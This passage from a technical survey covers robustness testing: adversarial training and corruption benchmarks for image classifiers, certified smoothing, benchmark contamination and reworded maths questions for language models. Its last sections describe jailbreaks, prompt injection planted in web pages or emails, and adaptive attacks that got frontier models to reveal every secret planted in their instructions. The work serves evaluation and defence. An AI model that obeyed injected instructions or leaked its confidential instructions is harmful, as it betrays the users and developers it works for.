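The loss in accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on the task and the threat model. It averaged 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The leading network in that CIFAR-10 setting classified 95.51% of pictures correctly when they were unaltered and 87.28% under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was slightly higher than the 95.34% of its ordinarily trained counterpart, but the two networks had different designs.

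None of this shows that adversarial training must reduce accuracy. It must in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, but Ilyas and colleagues describe very similar data for which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant. On that data, ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile rule, while adversarial training finds the accurate and resistant one. Whether accuracy must fall therefore depends on the data, and nobody has proved which kind CIFAR-10 is.

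More data doesn't settle the question either, because it can narrow or widen the gap between ordinary and adversarial accuracy. The example with 10,000 weak inputs can show both effects. Suppose again that the developer estimates the weights from the training set, without adversarial training. The errors on new examples are approximately as follows.

| Training examples | Unaltered | Worst change of up to 0.01 per input | Worst change of up to 0.06 per input |
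|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 11% | 99.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 2.3% | 99.9% |

As the data grow, the difference between ordinary and adversarial error shrinks from 28 points to about 2 under the weaker attack, but widens from about 81 points to almost 100 under the stronger one. It widens because the extra data make the rule better at using inputs that the attacker can reverse.

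Extra data can also increase the accuracy lost by choosing a resistant rule. With the reliable input added and very few training examples, a learner can't make much use of the weak inputs, so ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. With unlimited data, ignoring them raises the error from 0.05% to 5%.

People can still recognise CIFAR-10 pictures altered at 8/255, which is a reason for optimism. The attack doesn't erase the difference between a dog and a frog, whereas the 0.06 attack erases the difference between the two classes of weak inputs. The extra pictures that Rice and colleagues used also reduced adversarial error by more than six points. But they used 500,000 of them, ten times the size of the original training set, and about 40% of the answers under attack were still wrong.

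## ImageNet classifiers under noise, blur and attack

Adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate attacks, but everyday photographs are also degraded by darkness, fog and camera shake. In *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) call the notion of robustness "ill-defined" and treat resistance to attack and resistance to ordinary damage as separate branches. Experiments on photographs mostly support this separation, although training for one kind of resistance can help with parts of the other.

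### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in fifteen ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

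Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so the test includes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the same corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

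$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% after a change in brightness. The average of these ratios over the fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

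A network can get a low mCE simply by being accurate in general. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean pictures at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^5\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

The two formulas rank ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, image networks with 18 and 50 layers, in opposite orders. The table shows the calculation for JPEG compression. The errors for the two ResNets in the second and third rows are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

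| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 43.5% | 30.2% | **23.9%** |
| Average error after JPEG compression | 60.7% | 51.6% | **46.7%** |
| Increase | **17.2 points** | 21.4 points | 22.8 points |
| Corruption error, JPEG | 100 | 85 | **77** |
| Relative corruption error, JPEG | **100** | 126 | 132 |
| mCE, all fifteen corruptions | 100 | 84.7 | **76.7** |
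| Relative mCE, all fifteen corruptions | **100** | 103.9 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on compressed images, but it loses slightly more of its accuracy to compression. From results like these, Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that "corruption robustness in itself" barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that accuracy on clean images explains most of the improvement in mean corruption error (mCE).

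That conclusion depends on measuring the loss by subtraction, which favours less accurate networks because they have less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises by about 45 points and ResNet-50's by about 47, so ResNet-50 looks marginally worse. But ResNet-50 still classifies 29% of the noisy images correctly, while AlexNet manages only 11%. As a proportion of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 keeps nearly two fifths and AlexNet about a fifth.

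Relative corruption error most favours a classifier that answers "cat" to everything, whose error by this measure is zero if the classes are equally large. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) accept this consequence in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* because they want robustness to be a separate property from accuracy. They postulate that a constant classifier is maximally robust.

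The relative score still measures something that clean accuracy does not. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to many later layers, makes slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6%), but its mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) are both lower. All these networks date from 2012 to 2017, so their scores are not a guide to current vision models.

### Training for one and testing on the other

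In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained some networks on damaged pictures and others on attacked ones, then tested each on both. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs in five classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, so a network that loses no accuracy scores 1.

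They also chose their own ten corruptions: noise, blur, electrical interference, obstruction, contrast, brightness, colour, translation, rotation and upside-down pictures. They dropped JPEG compression because it hardly affected their ordinary network, and kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur because a network trained on one kind also coped with the others. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18. The attacker in the first row knows the network's weights and uses PGD, the step-by-step attack from adversarial training.

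| Alteration | Ordinary training | Training on the ten corruptions | Training on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | **0.42** |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | **0.96** | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | **0.95** | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | **0.97** | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | **0.98** | 0.75 |
| Mean of the ten corruptions | 0.85 | **0.97** | 0.85 |

Training on corruptions did not improve resistance to the attack, and training on attacks did not change the mean score for corruptions. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes".

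There is good evidence that resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee stability to image changes such as noise and blur, or vice versa. The evidence that the two are unrelated is much weaker. Training on attacks raised the scores for noise and blur a lot and lowered those for contrast, brightness, translation and colour, and these gains and losses happened to cancel out in the mean.

The gains and losses might not have cancelled with another list of corruptions. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. If we count noise three times and blur four times in these results, the ordinary network's mean falls to about 0.83 and the attack-trained network's rises to about 0.88. The experiment would then have seemed to show that adversarial training helps with ordinary damage. Laugros and colleagues had a reasonable argument for counting each family once, but any list of corruptions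 favours some networks over others.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one failed defence against attacks still helped with ordinary changes. Adversarial Logit Pairing is a training method meant to resist attacks, but other researchers had already broken it. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained this way on sequences of slightly changing pictures, such as a photograph that slides sideways one pixel at a time. Its answers flipped 41% less often than the original network's, but this stability did not mean that it could resist attacks.

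### Broad shading and fine detail

Adversarial training tends to help classifiers against noise and hurt them in fog. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. Noise puts much more of its energy into fine detail than natural photographs do, while fog and changes of contrast mostly alter the broad shading. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) propose that training on noise or attacks has these effects because it teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shading.

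Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10's small pictures. The table gives the average accuracy for each corruption over five severities. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

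| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | **96.9%** |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | **85.6%** |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | **80.5%** | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | **94.6%** |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | **95.3%** |
| Average of fifteen corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | **86.1%** |
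| mCE (ordinary training = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | **64** |

Adversarial training improved average accuracy under corruption by nearly four points but made mCE worse, because mCE divides the new error by the old one for each corruption and then averages the ratios. Under brightness changes, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, which counts as 255. Under impulse noise, it fell from 45.7% to 31.2%, which counts as 68. The brightness result moves the mean further, even though the change under noise affected more images.

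The adversarially trained network was 5.3 points less accurate than the ordinary one on the contrast corruption, but it was already 9.0 points less accurate on clean pictures. Its accuracy therefore fell slightly less from clean pictures to contrast-corrupted ones. On fog it did worse than the ordinary network both in accuracy and in the fall from clean accuracy. Training with Gaussian noise did real harm to performance on both contrast and fog.

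Yin and colleagues tested the explanation directly by adding noise of a fixed Euclidean length and varying only its frequency. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many mistakes as either the network trained on noise or the one trained on attacks. Both of those networks did far better than the ordinary one on high-frequency noise.

Networks can classify many ImageNet pictures from fine detail alone. When researchers removed the broad shading from the pictures, a network trained on what was left classified about half of them correctly, although a person could hardly see anything in them. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn from patterns people don't notice.

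But frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs broad shading, because natural pictures carry so much of their information there.

The adversarial changes that fooled the ordinary network were spread across low and high frequencies (coarse structure and fine detail), while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones. A defence that only filters out fine detail should therefore fail, and Yin and colleagues give this as the reason JPEG compression is a poor defence.

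The pattern may also differ for other networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design. The 2019 results are therefore a weak basis for predicting how newer kinds of network will behave in fog.

### The distance to the nearest mistake

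These experiments compare whole networks, but sometimes the question is whether a single prediction is robust. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer that rejects a customer and wants to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. Earlier researchers had proposed measuring a prediction's robustness by the distance from its input to the nearest adversarial example. Scher and Trügler argue that this distance doesn't measure the risk from accidental errors, and propose instead using the probability that a realistic error leaves the prediction unchanged.

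Tibo and colleagues describe noise stability and resistance to attack within one framework, based on the share of each input's altered copies that keep the original prediction. Noise stability is the average of this share over inputs, while resistance to attack counts only the inputs where the share is 100%. An input that keeps its prediction in 99.9% of copies therefore adds 0.999 to the noise stability total and nothing to the resistance total.

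A small calculation supports Scher and Trügler. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, each subject to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an example lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest mistake. If the boundary is a straight line, noise changes the prediction 2.3% of the time. If the boundary is a circle centred on the example, noise can cross it in any direction and changes the prediction 13.5% of the time, about six times as often, even though the nearest mistake is just as far away.

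The difference grows with the number of input dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 0.1 pushes fewer than one in $10^{23}$ noisy copies across a flat boundary at distance 1. The same noise pushes practically every copy across a spherical boundary at that distance, centred on the original input, because the noise has a typical length of 5.5.

Even when the decision boundary is flat, the direction of the input errors matters, because errors that run mostly parallel to the boundary rarely cross it. The distance to the nearest misclassified input doesn't depend on which errors are likely.

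Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on an iris flower dataset and a radar signal dataset, using 10,000 random alterations of each test example. The two measures gave partly different rankings of the examples, and how well they agreed depended on the size of the noise. Scher and Trügler acknowledge that the noise was invented, so these experiments illustrate the argument but can't show how much it matters in practice. The distance is also useful when errors can never be larger than it, because the prediction is then safe whatever shape the boundary has.

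They say their sampling method would fail for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, because nobody could explore all the surrounding space. This seems too pessimistic, because estimating how often a prediction changes doesn't require exploring all of it. If the prediction changes 5% of the time, 10,000 randomly perturbed copies will estimate that figure to within about half a percentage point, whether there are four inputs or 150,000. Describing realistic errors and estimating very rare failures are harder problems.

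### From noisy copies to a guarantee

Sampling can even provide a guarantee against attack if the developer changes the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any network $f$ and builds a new classifier $g$, called the smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, $g$ makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often.

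Suppose $f$ gives the winning answer on at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and any other answer on at most $p_B$. Then no alteration shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in Euclidean length can change the answer of $g$. Say $\sigma$ is 0.5, and $f$ answers "hog" on 99% of the noisy copies and "dog" on the other 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the radius is 1.16. If only 90% of the copies were "hog" and the rest "dog", it would be 0.64.

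The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with the observed shares. With two classes, this turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary lies straight across the attacker's path. An alteration of length $\|\delta\|$ then reduces the winning share from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 would reduce the share for "hog" from 99% to about 91% at worst. "Hog" still wins at any length below 1.16, where the worst-case share reaches 50%. These limits apply to any network with the same starting share.

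With two classes, the certified radius equals the distance that Ford and colleagues estimate from the error rate under noise. Cohen and colleagues turn this estimate into a guarantee for any network by classifying noisy copies of the input and taking the majority vote.

Their ImageNet results show the drawback. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size.

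| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | **67%** | **49%** |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

An attacker with a limit of 1.0 could change 100 pixels by about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by about 8. The figures come from 500 test pictures, so each could be off by a few points. They are lower bounds, so a stronger attack can't reduce them.

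The guarantee has several requirements:

- The deployed system has to use the vote. The guarantee doesn't cover $f$ on its own.
- The network has to be accurate under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy pictures.
- Certifying takes many copies. They used 100,000 per picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was wrong.
- The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the most they can certify is about 3.8 times $\sigma$.

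An ordinary prediction is faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

The guarantee also covers only changes up to a certain Euclidean length. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of a brightness step each, while the usual CIFAR-10 attack allows eight steps. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and reports a series of negative results about smoothing.

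An ordinary noise test does not provide this guarantee, even with the same noise, because it usually reports one average over the test set. The theorem requires the share of noisy copies classified correctly for each picture. An average accuracy of 99% could mean that the model classifies 99% of the noisy copies of every picture correctly, or that it is always right on 99% of the pictures and always wrong on the rest.

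The test also measures $f$, which can fail on inputs that noise almost never produces. A network could be right everywhere except within 0.01 of one particular photograph. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 moves that photograph by about 97, so a noisy copy would practically never land in the bad region. The network would pass noise tests but still misclassify the clean photograph. The vote would classify it correctly, because the network is right on almost all the noisy copies.

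### New photographs for the same test

All the ImageNet tests above start from the official validation photographs, and accuracy on those depends on how they were chosen. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar collected new ImageNet test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were less accurate on the new photographs, even though these contained no added noise or adversarial changes.

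Small differences in how people select photographs are a more plausible cause than researchers' years of choosing networks by their scores on the old photographs. If those choices were the main cause, the networks with the best old scores should have had little or no advantage on the new photographs. But accuracy on a new dataset tends to rise with accuracy on the old one, according to Vepakomma's notes.

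The selection of test photographs can greatly affect the estimated generalisation gap. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier has a training accuracy of 97%, and in testing it is right on 95% of photographs that people find easy to label and 55% of those they find ambiguous. If 80% of the test photographs are easy, its test accuracy is 87% and the estimated gap is 10 points. If only half are easy, its test accuracy is 75% and the estimated gap is 22 points.

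## Language models: new test questions, reworded prompts and attacks

Anyone can download ImageNet's training photographs and count a network's mistakes on them, but outsiders usually can't do this with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a collection that covers much of the public web, and its developer rarely publishes that collection. Test questions may well be in it, so outsiders can't be sure which data are training data and which are test data.

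The developer can still compute a training loss, which is the average cross-entropy over the pieces of text that the model has to predict. Outsiders can compute the same loss on recent text, but they can't calculate the generalisation gap because only the developer has the training loss to subtract. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures the loss on recent text and expresses it as compression. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/2, storing that piece takes one bit, and at 1/8 it takes three. *Uncheatable Eval* also warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the text is new to the model, presumably because a page published today can repeat one from ten years ago.

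### Contamination and twin tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it "nearly inevitable" for public tests because the training collections are so large. Developers often remove text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this can miss paraphrases and translations. According to *M-GATE* (2026), researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it, so some now keep their questions private or replace them regularly.

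The usual substitute for a generalisation gap is to write a new test that closely resembles the public one, and calculate

$$\text{twin gap}=\text{accuracy on the public test}-\text{accuracy on the new test}$$

Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the public questions and gets a share $a$ of all other questions right. If the public and new tests are equally hard, its public accuracy is $c+(1-c)a$, its new accuracy is $a$, and the twin gap is $c(1-a)$. A model that has memorised 20% of the public test has a gap of 10 points if its new accuracy is 50%, but only 1 point if its new accuracy is 95%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's training data did not contain the public questions.

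*CoEval* (2026) deliberately contaminated a small model by training it on 200 public science questions until it got all of them right. The model then scored 74% on 100 new questions, a gap of 26 points. Before this training, it scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the new ones, a gap of about 10 points. That smaller gap may exist because the new questions were harder or because the model had already seen some of the public ones. *CoEval* attributes the other 16 points to memorisation. That figure is rough, because with only 100 new questions, either score on them could be off by nine or ten points. The training also raised the score on new questions by 21 points, so the model did more than memorise answers.

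### GSM1k and its successors

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a closely matched set inspired by the re-collected ImageNet test.

Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model. The researchers dropped those that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality check, then removed more until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 problems. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

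The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that either the developers of these models had filtered the data more carefully, or strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a clear gap, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models. The formula $c(1-a)$ also supports this explanation.

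They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of whether that text was in its training data. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had little or no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. A gap can also arise without leaked questions if a developer trains on similar problems or keeps whichever version of a model scores best on the public test.

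GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. Its makers promised to publish it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked questions directly. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models with only the initial training on text) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. This correction can be too harsh, because a model might have solved a leaked question anyway. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 100 of those 800 were leaked, it scores 70% with no credit for the leaked questions and about 78% if they are removed from the test.

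*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid part of each test item and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill it in. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that they have memorised parts of the public tests, but it doesn't show how much that raises their scores.

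### A coding test that models had seen

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It measures how many of 500 real faults in open-source Python software a model can fix, and checks each fix by running tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended abandoning it, partly because frontier models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*).

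The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote a working fix every time might score only about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. The original fixes pass the tests, so a model that remembered them could do better than one that wrote its own. Near the top of the range, a model could therefore score higher because it remembered more fixes, without being better at programming.

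OpenAI's audit doesn't include a twin test, so it gives no estimate of how many points contamination added. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken. New questions can measure a gap only if their answers are marked correctly.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing only the names doesn't change the answer, so it tests stability, much like adding noise to a photograph. Changing the numbers does change the answer, so the result is partly a reworded question and partly a new one. They also tested the effect of adding a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer.

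The table shows accuracy for five of the 25 models. The third column gives the average over the 50 sets.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | **94.9%** | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | **96.0%** | 92.7% | **77.4%** |

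Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models imitate solutions from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

### Whether the drop is real

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that 100 original questions are too few for most of these comparisons. If a model gets 88 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 80% to 93%, so Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new versions is not surprising. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse there, and one did significantly better.

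Two of those four results may come from copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same average and spread on the new versions for the base model Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned counterpart, and likewise for Llama3-8b, although scores on the original questions differ by more than ten points within each pair.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later revision. They argue that anyone who understands a question should solve every version of it, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a random event with a fixed chance of being correct. They instead treat the score on the original 100 questions as exact and test whether the average over the 50 new sets differs from it. Most of the drops are significant by that test, though they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

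The reply is right that changing "Sophie" to "Anna" shouldn't matter. But that doesn't justify treating the original score as exact, because the original names and numbers are only one way of filling the templates. It is fairer to compare the drop with the variation among scores on the 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is 1.7 times the standard deviation of its 50 scores, which is weak evidence. Phi-2's drop of 11.6 points is 3.3 times the standard deviation and is hard to explain by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues' test in effect divides the standard deviation by about seven (the square root of 50), which makes Phi-3.5-mini's drop appear to be about 12 standard errors.

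The new questions may also involve harder arithmetic. In the paper's example, the original question has 62 toys, while the template uses totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that on this template the larger numbers alone would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini but by less than one point for Llama3-8b-instruct. Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They found that 98.9% of the calculations Gemma2-9b-it wrote out were right on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the new versions. If a question takes three calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by nearly two points, about a quarter of that model's drop.

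Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, when chance alone would produce about one. Allowing for larger numbers removed the significance for four of the eight. This suggests that the effect is real for some models but much less general than the 2024 paper implied. (For the other twelve, 100 original questions may simply be too few to detect a drop.)

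Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the eight worked examples that precede each question. When the new examples were in ordinary language, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply and the model often gave no answer. They cite earlier work in which changing letter case or swapping a separator drastically changed models' outputs. They tested only small, older models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

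Despite the statistical dispute, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) still describes the original result as showing that new names and numbers "significantly reduce performance".

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, which Ivanova and colleagues agree was significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

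*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clauses to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which could easily be chance.

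According to the post, the models had mostly guessed, reasonably, that the extra information mattered. This objection is serious because a test of stability must leave the correct answer unchanged. If, in a question, someone later reviews three of a player's baskets and counts them as two-pointers, it is fair to change the total.

But the filter may have removed too much. One of the rejected clauses says that the same bags held 8 kilograms each "last season", which most people would ignore when asked about this season. If GPT-5.5 is misled by the same clauses as the other models, it will tend to label those clauses ambiguous, and the remaining questions will be the ones models find easy. A second model, Claude Opus, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. The drop was still close to zero on the clauses Claude Opus kept. But both judges were language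 models, so having people mark the clauses would be a better test.

### Attacks from a fixed list and attacks that adapt

Most attacks on language models use text. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to give harmful help that it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for another person. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack works.

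The attacker can usually write whatever they like, so no norm limits these attacks. Instead, the threat model has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets, whether they see the model's replies and what counts as success.

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of attacks. As with attacks on images, the result can overestimate the defence's resistance but not underestimate it. A developer who knows the list can also tune the defence to recognise the prompts on it, which makes the list as unreliable as a contaminated benchmark. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defended model responds.

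Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time, and one with 300 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should need fewer. A low average success rate per attempt is therefore closer to the result of a noise test than to a measurement of the worst case.

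*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. In the retest, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while a fixed attack succeeded in none.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Fixed attacks had low success rates against the defences that resisted them best, but adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against those same defences. That figure probably overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases selected as vulnerable, to reduce computation.

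Larger models also leak secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an adaptive attacker over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets planted in the target's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, all revealed every secret. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, and Claude took longer.

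The same study tested nine configurations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a separate program that checked each reply before delivering it, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence for checking replies outside the model, at least for keeping secrets. It is much weaker evidence when the model can send emails or delete files, because the model may do harm before there is any reply to check.

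### Models with more than one measurement

None of these studies reports all three results for the same model, namely the gap between its scores on the original and new test questions, the effect of rewording prompts, and the attack success rate. Three models have at least two of these results.

| Model | New questions | Rewording | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6 points lower on GSM1k | 11.6 points lower with new names and numbers | – |
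| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fills in hidden parts less often than on public tests | 0 to 2 points lower with filtered irrelevant clauses | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Fills in hidden parts less often than on public tests | – | Leaked every secret within 10 rounds |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the tests differ. Completing the Claude row with the attack result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would also be wrong, because that is a different model.

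Both of Phi-2's drops are measured from its score on GSM8K questions, so they aren't independent evidence of the same weakness. If Phi-2 had seen some of those questions in training, its starting score would be inflated and both drops would be larger. Contamination can therefore make a model appear sensitive to rewording. The drop on GSM-Symbolic may be larger partly because its questions have larger numbers, while GSM1k's answers were matched in size to GSM8K's. Długosz and colleagues found that Phi-2's drop was no longer significant when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic.

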